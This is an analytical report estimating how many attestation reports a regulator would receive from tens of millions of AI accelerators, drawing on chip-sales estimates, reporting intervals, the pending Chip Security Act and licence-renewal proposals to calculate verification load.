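# Estimating the load on a regulator that verifies reports from every frontier AI accelerator

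## What a regulator would check, and how the load is calculated

In remote attestation, a device uses a signed statement to prove its identity and state to a distant party. Hardware security keys and cloud servers already use it. Some proposals for governing AI would extend it to AI accelerators, the processors built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Each accelerator would regularly send a signed report about itself to a regulator, whose servers would check every report.

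Such a scheme could cover tens of millions of chips. Whether checking their reports would overwhelm a government agency depends mostly on how many chips report, how often they report, how large each report is and how much work it takes to check one.

### What the reports would be for

A location report would help show whether an exported chip is still with the buyer the government approved. A report on the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would show whether anyone has altered the code that its other readings depend on. A report of how much computation the chip has done would let a regulator test what a developer declares about a training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds a list of the chips that work together in one cluster, because a developer who reports only some of them could hide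 part of a training run.

Regulators now get this information by other means, or not at all. According to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, works from trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and inspections abroad. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite these checks. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures for computation, and none of them has an independent technical way to check those figures.

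Chips cannot yet supply all of this equally well. Nvidia's newest generations of chips can already sign measurements of their firmware. Because a chip could sign false coordinates, the leading method of verifying location times a signal between the chip and servers in known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the reply time puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from each server. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Trustworthy metering of computation is the furthest off. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough chips carry it. Nvidia's H100 has counters that track operations, but its designers meant them for debugging,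 and software can access them through the firmware.

Most of these differences add little to the regulator's workload. A reading from a computation counter, for example, adds a few bytes to a report that the chip is signing anyway. Location is the exception, because each timing server sends the chip a separate challenge and checks the signed reply.

### One exchange, step by step

At the factory, the chip receives or generates a private key, which should never leave it, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check its signatures. The manufacturer then signs a certificate stating that this public key belongs to a genuine chip. Usually several certificates form a chain from the manufacturer's root key to the individual chip, with each certified key used to sign the next certificate. The verifier, the service that checks reports, holds a trusted copy of the public root key.

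An exchange then runs as follows.

1. The verifier generates a nonce, a fresh random number, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip collects its measurements. These are cryptographic hashes of its firmware and settings, short fingerprints that change completely if anyone alters even one bit of the original. It signs the measurements and the nonce together with its private key and sends back the result, along with its certificates.
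3. The verifier follows the certificate chain up to the root key, checking the signature on each certificate, and then checks the chip's signature on the report itself.
4. The verifier confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares each measurement with its reference value, the approved hash for that firmware version or setting.
5. The verifier records the outcome, with the identity of the chip and the time.

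Step 3 involves most of the cryptographic work. The comparisons in step 4, such as checking one hash against another, take almost no computation. A firmware hash must match exactly, but a count of operations need only fall within a permitted range.

The nonce stops a chip's owner from resending one good report for months. However, *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, notes that the nonce proves only that the chip signed the report after the nonce existed, not that it took its measurements after that point. A chip could measure its firmware when it starts up, store the values and sign them weeks later. The designers of a reporting scheme would therefore have to specify when the chip takes its measurements as well as when it signs them.

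Anyone who extracts a chip's private key can forge reports that pass the check. A certificate also shows only that a chip is genuine, not that it is where it should be or that its present owner may have it. To check those, the regulator needs a register of chips and permitted owners, and has to look up each report in it. The regulator also needs the register to know which chips should have reported, because a smuggler's easiest option may be to keep a chip from reporting at all.

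### Who sends what to whom

*RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, defines standard names for the parties involved. The attester is the device that produces the report, called "evidence". The verifier appraises the report and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to decide, for example, whether to let a machine onto a network or, in the case of AI chips, whether to open an investigation. The chip's manufacturer would probably be both the endorser, which vouches for the device's key, and the reference value provider, which supplies the approved values. A regulator would thus depend on Nvidia, Google and other manufacturers to supply data promptly. If a firmware update shipped before its reference values arrived, chips that had correctly installed it would fail the check.

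Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to route the messages. In the passport model, the device sends its report to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows that result to whoever asks. Microsoft's Azure Attestation, a commercial verifier, works roughly this way for certain protected virtual machines. When such a machine starts, the service receives a report with the machine's firmware measurements, checks them and issues a signed token, which unlocks the keys to the machine's disk. In the background-check model, the device gives its report to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier and waits for the answer.

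The choice determines who carries the load. Under the passport model, a manufacturer or cloud company could run the verifier, and the regulator would check one signature on each result instead of a whole chain of certificates. But the regulator would have to trust the company to check the reports properly, even though some might come from the company's own chips. A regulator that wanted to avoid this could be both verifier and relying party, an arrangement that Birkholz and colleagues treat as a variant of the background check. Every report would then go to the regulator's own servers. This is the case to estimate because it puts the heaviest load on the regulator, and if that load is manageable, handing part of the work to others can only reduce it.

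As of early December 2026, no regulator is known to run such a service. The nearest equivalent is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data centres. A small program on the server collects signed measurements from each GPU. Nvidia's attestation service compares them with reference files that the company produces with its firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. These integrity checks run daily or on demand, and only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. Older Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, can send health data through the service but not attestation data.

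On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced an expansion of its export-control compliance programmes that will require "neoclouds" outside the US, firms that rent out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Voltgrid News reported that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that customers can use the data in BIS audits, though Nvidia had not said whether BIS would see any of it outside an audit. The technical exchange therefore exists at modest scale, but the reports go to Nvidia. A legal mandate was still pending. On 18 November the Chip Security Act, a bill on verifying where exported chips are, was under negotiation as part of the annual defence bill (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

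### The load formulas

Four formulas give the load. Let N be the number of accelerators that must report (the fleet size) and T the number of seconds between consecutive reports from the same accelerator (the reporting interval). The report rate is N/T reports per second. The other three results follow from this rate by multiplication.

If one million chips each report once an hour, the verifier receives 1,000,000 / 3,600, or about 278, reports a second. We also assume that each report has four signatures (one on the report and three on certificates) and is 10,000 bytes long. Both figures are round placeholders.

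| Quantity | Formula | One million chips, hourly |
|---|---|---|
| Report rate | N / T | 278 reports a second |
| Signature checks | report rate × signatures per report | 1,111 checks a second |
| Traffic | report rate × bytes per report | 2.8 megabytes a second |
| Storage | traffic × retention time | 88 terabytes for one year |

All four quantities are proportional to the number of chips. The first three are also inversely proportional to the reporting interval, as is storage if the regulator keeps every report. In the main case for the estimates, fifty million chips reporting hourly produce 13,889 reports a second. Moving any fleet from daily reports to one a minute multiplies its load by 1,440, so the interval can matter more than the exact number of chips. If all of the roughly 100,000 GPUs under Fleet Intelligence could attest and did so once a day, Nvidia's service would handle a little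 over one report a second.

The formulas give averages, as if reports arrived evenly through the interval, but many chips might report at the same moment. They also treat the number of signatures to check per report as fixed. Thousands of chips may share the upper certificates in their chains, and a verifier that stores the results of checking those certificates need not check them again. A report with four signatures can then require only two new checks, or one if the verifier has also stored the result for the chip's own certificate.

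The table leaves out the memory for nonces. A verifier has to store each nonce until the reply arrives or the time limit passes. With 278 exchanges starting every second and a limit of one minute, it stores at most about 16,700 nonces at once. For 50 million chips it would store about 833,000, which would still fit easily in the memory of one ordinary server. Birkholz and colleagues describe two other ways to show that a report is fresh, which a verifier could use if storing nonces became a problem. The chip can sign a timestamp, which requires a clock that its owner cannot reset. Or a central service can send every chip the same identifier and replace it at regular intervals. The verifier then stores only the last few identifiers, however many chips there are, but it cannot date a report more precisely than the period for which each identifier is valid.

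### What would count as a bottleneck

A large number of reports is a bottleneck only if the load of verifying them determines the cost, delay or feasibility of the whole scheme.

Verification largely determines the scheme's running cost if servers, network and storage make up a large share of it, and a cheaper way of checking would then noticeably reduce the total. If they cost little compared with the salaries of the people who follow up failed reports, cheaper checking would make little difference.

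Delay is more sensitive to a shortfall in capacity, because a verifier that is even slightly too small falls further behind every hour. Suppose the service in the example can check 250 reports a second while 278 arrive. It checks 900,000 an hour but receives a million, so the backlog grows by 100,000 an hour. After one day, 2.4 million reports are waiting, and a new arrival waits two hours and 40 minutes, longer than the hourly interval the service was meant to meet. If capacity is just above the arrival rate, the backlog doesn't build up in this way. The regulator therefore has to be able to afford capacity above the arrival rate, with a margin for busy moments.

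Checking the reports is infeasible if nobody could build a service of the required size with existing technology. This criterion covers only the checking. A scheme might also be unworkable because chips cannot yet meter their own computation reliably, or because owners can extract keys from them, but giving the regulator more servers would not fix either problem.

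## How many accelerators would have to report

The fleet size N is a count of physical chips, because each chip sends its own report however powerful it is. By late 2025 the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million, about half of them Nvidia's, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research group Epoch AI. That page was updated on 18 November 2026 but still gives the total for late 2025, so the size of the present fleet has to be estimated from sales trends.

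The table below adds up quarterly sales estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026. The estimates start in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the others.

| Designer | Chips sold to late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.5 million |
| Google | 5.7 million |
| Amazon | 3.5 million |
| Huawei | 1.25 million |
| AMD | 0.8 million |
| Total | 20.7 million |

Two errors in this total nearly cancel. It includes about 1.1 million Amazon chips that Epoch AI later removed, and it omits most of Nvidia's and Google's sales in the last two months of 2025 and all of AMD's in the last three. If the missing sales continued at the previous quarter's pace, they would add about 1.3 million chips. The corrected total is about 21 million, so "roughly 20 million" is still accurate.

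### How Epoch AI arrives at the count

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI mostly estimates the numbers from financial data. For Nvidia, it takes the quarterly revenue from AI processors and servers, splits it between chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price.

The estimated number of GPUs depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the H100 and H200, the main chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation. That makes 4.2 million GPUs at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company sold 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million of the newer Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell figure is about 15% below Huang's, perhaps because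 the model uses too high a price or assigns too much of the revenue to Hopper.

The other designers are harder to count. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Google and divides it by an estimated price per chip, based on production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. That price is about $12,000 for the v7, the newest TPU in the data, but one research firm put it at $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

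Epoch AI first inferred from data-centre evidence that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but in February 2026 Amazon disclosed 1.4 million. Estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 range from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips to about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI uses the higher figure.

Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database span a factor of about two. The overall total should be more certain, because some errors offset each other and Nvidia's disclosures cover a large part of it. Still, the true figure could easily be 25% above or below 20 million. An error of that size would affect the regulator's load far less than the choice of reporting interval.

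### Three ways to get the number wrong

H100-equivalents measure computing capacity, but they are easy to mistake for a count of chips. Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Nvidia's B300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and Google's older TPU v5e as about 0.2, yet each chip would send one report.

Confusing computing capacity with the number of chips is a hard mistake to notice in figures for the end of 2025, because the two totals were close. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total capacity sold by then at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as the number of chips. Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a figure of "more than 15 million". But capacity grows faster than the number of chips. If the capacity sold in 2026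 is 2.5 times the capacity sold in 2025, total capacity sold will pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, when the number of chips will probably be between 30 and 40 million.

Blackwell GPUs are harder to count because each has two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package, and Nvidia sometimes counts each die as a GPU. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs, which Epoch AI halves to get 3 million. Counted by die, a server rack sold as having 72 GPUs has 144. For attestation, the unit to count is whatever holds its own signing key and sends its own report. The fleet sizes here assume that each package has one key and sends one report. If a regulator wanted a separate report from each die, the Blackwell part of the load would double.

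Finally, not every chip that has shipped is running. A chip in a warehouse cannot report because it has no power, although the regulator would still want it in the register. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. The gap between shipped and running is smaller when counted in individual chips, because uninstalled chips are the newest and most powerful. With the Amazon correction, the January table implies that about 18.5 million chips were running if installation takes three months, and about 16 million if it takes six.

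Retirements matter less for now. Epoch AI does not subtract them, and thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years. Even if every chip lasted only three years, the chips retired by the end of 2025 would be those sold in 2022, and the table shows fewer than a million of them.

### Which chips are "frontier" chips

A law that required reports from "frontier" accelerators would have to define them, and the definition could cut N by more than half.

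| Who must report | Chips, late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Every data-centre AI chip | about 20 million |
| Chips with at least 90% of an H100's peak performance | about 10 million |
| Chips with at least an H100's peak performance | about 7.7 million |
| Chips used by five leading AI developers | perhaps 6 to 8 million |

The broadest definition would also include some chips that Epoch AI does not count. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips, and Microsoft, Intel and start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq make accelerators too. Epoch AI thinks the designers it leaves out account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. Their share of chips could be larger, because most of Meta's are probably much weaker than an H100. Even this definition would exclude gaming GPUs.

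A performance threshold is simple to apply because a chip's specification does not change when its owner moves it. But the number of chips covered depends heavily on where the threshold is set. A threshold of one H100 would exclude Google's TPU v6e, which performs at about 93% of an H100 and accounts for 2.3 million chips in Epoch AI's January table. It would also exclude the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with export controls on China. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s.

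A regulator could instead cover only chips in large clusters, on the reasoning that training a frontier model needs many chips working together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) catalogued more than 500 large systems, the largest with over 100,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 714,000 Trainium2 chips in late December 2025. It also reports that the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

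No public source gives the number of chips in clusters above a given size, but the number that leading developers use gives a rough idea of how many a rule based on cluster size might cover. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had 20 to 30% of the AI computing capacity running at the end of 2025, and that the AI labs within Google and Meta had about another 15%. If their chips had average computing power, these developers were using between six and eight million of them.

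An owner could evade a cluster rule, though, by splitting a cluster on paper or connecting chips from several small sites, and the regulator could not easily tell without reports from the supposedly exempt chips. If the rule instead covered the chips that developers currently use for frontier training, the set of chips that had to report would change over time. In Epoch AI's analysis of leading chip designs, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Many chips are still used for other work after that.

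Geography could also reduce the number of chips that report. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China. The Chinese government would be unlikely to let chips in China report to a foreign regulator. The January table includes about three million chips made by Huawei or made by Nvidia for China, which is 14% of all chips. This is higher than China's share of capacity because many of its chips are weak.

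The estimates below use the broadest definition and assume that every chip it covers can sign a report. A scheme limited at first to the GPUs that Nvidia's service can already check (Blackwell and later) would start with far fewer chips.

### Who owns them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter. These are again shares of capacity, but the five companies' share of chips is probably no lower, since Google's TPUs make up 27% of the chips in the January table.

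Companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, mostly rent their capacity from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). If the duty to report fell on owners, five companies could set up reporting for most of the fleet in their own data centres, and the regulator would agree formats and schedules with a handful of engineering teams. The remaining 29% of capacity belongs to many more owners, including smaller cloud companies, universities, governments and other firms. They would account for a minority of the reports but most of the organisations the regulator had to deal with.

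### How fast the fleet is growing

Epoch AI's growth rates describe computing capacity, which rises both because companies buy more chips and because each new chip is more powerful. Dividing the growth in capacity by the growth in performance per chip gives a rough estimate of growth in the number of chips.

The number of accelerators sold is growing by an estimated 56% a year. This comes from dividing the growth in capacity sold each quarter, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, by the growth in performance per chip, about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a higher rate of growth in capacity sold since 2022, 3.3-fold a year, which would mean that the number of chips sold roughly doubles every year. But that period includes the boom of 2023, when quarterly additions of capacity grew about sixfold, according to Epoch AI.

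Even this looks high for the recent past. In the January table, capacity sold rose 2.9-fold between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, while the number of chips sold rose only 20%, from 2.25 million to 2.70 million. With Amazon's figures corrected, the rise in chips is closer to 10%. The average chip sold went from 0.6 to 1.4 H100-equivalents that year, much more than a 1.6-fold increase, because Blackwell was replacing Hopper and Google was moving to more powerful TPUs.

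Google's TPUs show the same pattern a year later. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with a capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents. The January table lists about 780,000 for the third quarter of 2025, with a capacity of 0.8 million H100-equivalents. Capacity rose 2.5-fold while the number of chips hardly changed.

Newer chips each use more silicon and memory, so a fixed supply of memory, which was scarce in late 2025, equips fewer of them. Revenue forecasts can also mislead about the number of chips, because newer chips can cost more. According to The Stack's *Broadcom's revenue booms, but AI labs need help buying custom chips*, Broadcom's finance chief projects that its AI revenue will double again in 2027 and 2028. But Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about three times as much for a TPU v7 as for a v6e, so Broadcom's revenue could double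 even if it sold fewer chips.

The next table starts from 20 million chips at the end of 2025 and sales of 10 million during that year, both rounded, and does not subtract retired chips.

| Yearly growth in chips sold | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Reaches 50 million | Reaches 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 33 million | 48 million | early 2028 | spring 2030 |
| 56% | 36 million | 60 million | late summer 2027 | early 2029 |
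| 100% | 40 million | 80 million | spring 2027 | spring 2028 |

The 25% row is closest to recent sales, and the 100% row comes from the older growth rate. The 25% row looks more likely than the 100% row, though chip production could speed up again. Epoch AI notes that the recent slowdown may partly reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, for which the company had recorded no sales by July 2026.

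Retirements would push the later dates back. If every chip lasted five years, 25% growth would bring the running fleet to 100 million around the end of 2030 rather than in the spring of that year. If sales stopped growing, the fleet would level off at yearly sales multiplied by the average life of a chip. With sales of ten million chips a year and an average life of six years, it would level off at 60 million.

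### The three fleet sizes

A fleet of 20 million accelerators matches the number the five designers had shipped by the end of 2025. It can also represent a later fleet under a narrower rule that covers only chips at least as powerful as an H100. The January table lists 7.7 million of these chips, but they make up a growing share of sales and could pass 20 million in about 2027.

The main case is fifty million accelerators. At the growth rates in the table, the fleet reaches that size between spring 2027 and early 2028. A scheme covering all data-centre AI chips could hardly begin much earlier, because passing legislation, building the service and fitting chips with the right functions would all take time.

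We use a fleet of 100 million accelerators to test whether a system built for the main case could handle several more years of growth. The fleet could reach that size as early as 2028 if sales double every year, or after 2030 if sales grow slowly and owners retire old chips.

### Other parts that could report

Other parts of an AI server besides the GPUs can run altered firmware. Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell GPUs in racks of 72, called NVL72, and Epoch AI notes that these have one CPU for every two GPUs. The rack also has switch chips, which pass data between the GPUs, and network adapters, which connect it to other racks. The numbers below are for a fully equipped rack of the GB200 version.

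| Part | Number in the rack | Reports per GPU, adding each part in turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 1 |
| CPUs | 36 | 1.5 |
| Switch chips | 18 | 1.75 |
| Network adapters | 108 | 3.25 |

The adapters are 72 ordinary network cards and 36 data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. Some racks have only 18 data processing units, which lowers the final figure to 3. Servers built around TPUs or Trainium chips have a different mix.

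To check where a GPU is, the regulator needs a report only from that GPU. Reports from the other parts matter if the regulator wants to know whether someone has tampered with the machine around the GPU, or which GPUs work together in a cluster, since the traffic between them passes through the switches and network adapters.

A fleet of 50 million GPUs in such racks would have about 162 million reporting devices if every part reported separately, more than the largest fleet considered here. If each rack instead combined its parts' reports into one, the same fleet would send only about 700,000 reports per interval.

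## How often each accelerator would report

No law yet fixes how often an AI chip must report, so the reporting interval T depends on what the regulator needs to find out. One report a day is enough to look for smuggled chips. The regulator might need a report every hour to stop a training run close to a legal limit on computation. A report every minute could be necessary only for closely monitoring what chips do during training, and even then less demanding methods would probably work.

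### What the Chip Security Act would require

The closest thing to a reporting rule is the Chip Security Act, a pending US bill on exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025).

The committee's text, as Rehman quotes it, gives the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip. In June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding a revised version to the House's annual defence bill. It lists the mechanisms from which Commerce could choose:

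- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chip is supposed to be
- periodic attestations by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips
- location pings, which time signals between the chip and a trusted server
- any other mechanism, or combination, that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

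An "attestation" in this list is a company's assurance about its chips, not a signed report from a chip.

Neither text sets an interval. "Periodic" could mean weekly or yearly, and in Huizenga's version the word does not apply to location pings. Any interval would have to come from Commerce's regulations. If Huizenga's version became law at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to propose those regulations by late September 2027 and finish them by the end of that year.

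The regulator might also receive very few reports under the Act. Under the March text, Commerce's final rule had to include a duty to inform BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still with a permitted user. Huizenga's version makes that duty optional. Both versions allow but do not require Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. BIS could therefore receive only reports of failures, while exporters or their contractors handle the routine checks.

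Huizenga's version would also cover fewer chips, because it exempts those inside the United States and leaves out CPUs and network switches. About 28% of the world's AI computing capacity is outside the US. If the same share of chips were abroad, a fleet of 50 million would include about 14 million outside the US, and daily reports from them would come to about 162 a second. The real number would be lower at first, because the requirement applies when a company exports or transfers a chip, not to chips already installed abroad that stay where they are.

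By early December the Chip Security Act's chances of becoming law looked good. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills, and Congress might release the whole package within days, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Act is probably one of the three, because in November it was among three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's defence bill (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

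### How long a missing chip goes unnoticed

Suppose a chip reports at fixed intervals of T, and a thief disconnects it between two reports. The verifier notices when the next report fails to arrive. If the theft is equally likely at any moment in the interval, detection takes T/2 on average and T at most. A thief who knows the schedule will disconnect the chip just after it reports, so a cautious regulator should plan for a delay of T.

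In practice, nobody will investigate a single missed report, because machines lose power, networks fail and technicians take servers apart. If the regulator acts only after k missed reports in a row, the delay becomes (k − ½)T on average and kT at most, where T is the time between reports.

| Reporting interval | Average delay | Longest delay | Average delay if the regulator waits for three missed reports |
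|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 2.5 minutes |
| One hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2.5 hours |
| One day | 12 hours | 1 day | 2.5 days |
| One week | 3.5 days | 7 days | 17.5 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 225 days |

A regulator might instead allow a fixed grace period. Huizenga's version of the Act, for example, would have Commerce allow "reasonable time" to check or repair a mechanism before anyone has to report a failure. With a two-day grace period, daily reports would reveal a missing chip after 2.5 days on average. Hourly reports would reveal it after an average of two days and half an hour, which is less than 12 hours sooner, but the load would be 24 times as heavy.

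### Reports at power-on

The least demanding schedule is a report each time a chip starts up. According to Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, the Act's ping option would require a GPU to signal its location when it comes online. If the average chip restarted once a month, a fleet of 50 million would send about 19 reports a second.

Moving a chip cuts its power, so a stolen chip would have to restart in its new location, but the thief could keep it off the network. Because no report is due at any particular time, the verifier cannot tell a stolen chip from one that has kept running, and a theft could go unnoticed indefinitely. An honest owner's chip that ran for six months without a restart would also go six months without a check.

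A report at power-on is still worth having alongside a regular schedule. The regulator can use it to learn that a newly delivered chip has arrived and to identify the chip's firmware as soon as it loads.

### Periodic location checks

Researchers who favour location checks have mostly not said how often to run them. Tavenner reports that Georgetown's researchers require any method of locating chips to be repeatable, verifiable, accurate and secure, and that only physical inspections and location pings currently meet all four conditions. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, says checks based on signal delay give near-real-time information, which implies that a regulator could run them as often as it liked. She suggests using them for initial detection, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

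That second step is slow, and its speed largely determines how often the first is worth doing. An investigator who has to arrange a visit to a data centre abroad gains little from hearing about a missing chip 12 hours earlier. Daily checks are therefore frequent enough, and weekly ones might be. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already checks firmware daily.

If checks came every three months, an owner could lend a few racks of servers to a banned customer for two months and have them back in place for the next check. With daily checks, lending them out would not be worth the trouble. A longer interval also gives an owner more time to run altered firmware and then restore the approved version before the next report.

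For chips that smugglers divert before installation, T hardly matters. Avellar notes that delay-based checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the Georgetown researchers, told Tavenner that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and could be diverted at each sale. A chip that has never reported cannot miss a report, so the regulator would have to record in its register when each chip left the factory and set a deadline for its first report. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* also recommends combining location checks with a central register. If installation normally takes three to six months, the deadline could hardly be shorter. The regulator might then not suspect that a chip had been stolen from a warehouse until the deadline passed, even if installed chips reported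 every minute.

### Renewing a licence to operate

Some proposals would make a chip stop working, or lose some functions, unless it regularly renewed its permission to run. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can check and restrict what the chip does. This processor would have to install a firmware update regularly, "e.g., every three months", or it would block the chip. Whoever controlled the rules could change the interval. The hardware could also require an unexpired licence for certain computations, such as those above a set size.

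At one renewal every 90 days, 50 million chips would together contact the regulator about six times a second. The 90-day interval is the only one stated in the proposals discussed here, and it produces one of the lightest loads.

The longer a licence lasts, the longer a stolen chip can keep working. With 90-day licences, a thief gets 45 days of use on average and 90 at most. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak at 16-bit precision. In 45 days, 1,000 stolen chips could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 16% of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for extra duties on AI models. Weekly licences would cut the average to 3.5 days and the computation to about 1.2 × 10²³ operations.

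Very short licences would be risky for honest owners, because a fault at the regulator could shut down their chips. With hourly licences, a one-hour outage would stop the whole fleet. If chips with three-month licences tried to renew after two months, the regulator would have a month to repair its service before any of them stopped. Renewing that early would raise the rate to only about ten reports a second.

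One design could put a heavy load on the regulator even if licences were rarely renewed. Ansari describes a proposal to spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across each chip, each generating its own nonces and checking licences independently. If every block needed its own signed licence, renewing 50 million chips every 90 days would take about 64,000 signatures a second. The regulator would have to make these signatures, whereas it only has to check the signatures on ordinary reports.

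Congress has not adopted this approach, though Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, wants it to. Reuters reported that he had earlier planned a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Huizenga's version of the act states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch. But according to Newsroom America, Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences for advanced GPUs and a licence check before a chip could connect.

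### Running totals of computation

If a chip's owner could not reset its operation counter, the regulator could read it infrequently without missing any operations, just as a car's odometer can be read once a year without losing any miles. To compare a developer's declared total with the counters, the regulator needs only one set of readings before the training run and another after it. Longer intervals between readings make it harder to separate the run from other work on the same chips. With monthly readings, the figures for a three-week run could include several weeks of other work. Daily readings would reduce that to at most a day at each end of the run.

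More frequent readings matter if the regulator wants to intervene before a run passes a limit. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second as before, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ a second in total and reaches 10²⁵ in 250,000 seconds, a little under three days. If the run crosses the limit just after a reading, it continues until the next one. It could therefore exceed the limit by up to 35% with daily readings and up to 1.4% with hourly readings.

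Some researchers cited by Ansari would raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ operations. The same cluster would take 29 days to reach that limit, so with daily readings it could exceed the limit by at most 3.5% before the next reading. Hourly reports are therefore necessary only when the limit is low for the size of the cluster or the regulator insists on a very small margin.

Some designs have no fixed reporting interval. Ansari describes chips with a usage allowance that shrinks with each computation, and others that stop automatically at a set total. A chip with an allowance has to contact the regulator only when the allowance runs low, so the interval equals the allowance divided by the chip's speed. An allowance of 10²¹ operations would last the chip in this example 29 days, or twice as long if the chip were idle half the time. Cloud companies could do something similar without new hardware.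 Ansari cites a proposal that they track the chip-hours each customer uses and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold.

### Records of the workload during training

A total does not show what the computation was for, so a regulator would also need information about the workload. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power consumption, network traffic and how busy the processor cores are, though nobody has systematically tested them against users trying to disguise their work. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop training unless the developer regularly tested the model's capabilities. Neither gives an interval for reports to a regulator.

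The one-minute interval is therefore an assumption, chosen to be demanding. A short interval is useful because a snapshot, unlike a running total, contains nothing about the time between snapshots. If a chip sends one every hour, a ten-minute job that starts at a random time has a one-in-six chance of appearing in a snapshot. A developer who knew the schedule could fit the job between two snapshots every time. Reports every minute would leave almost no room for this.

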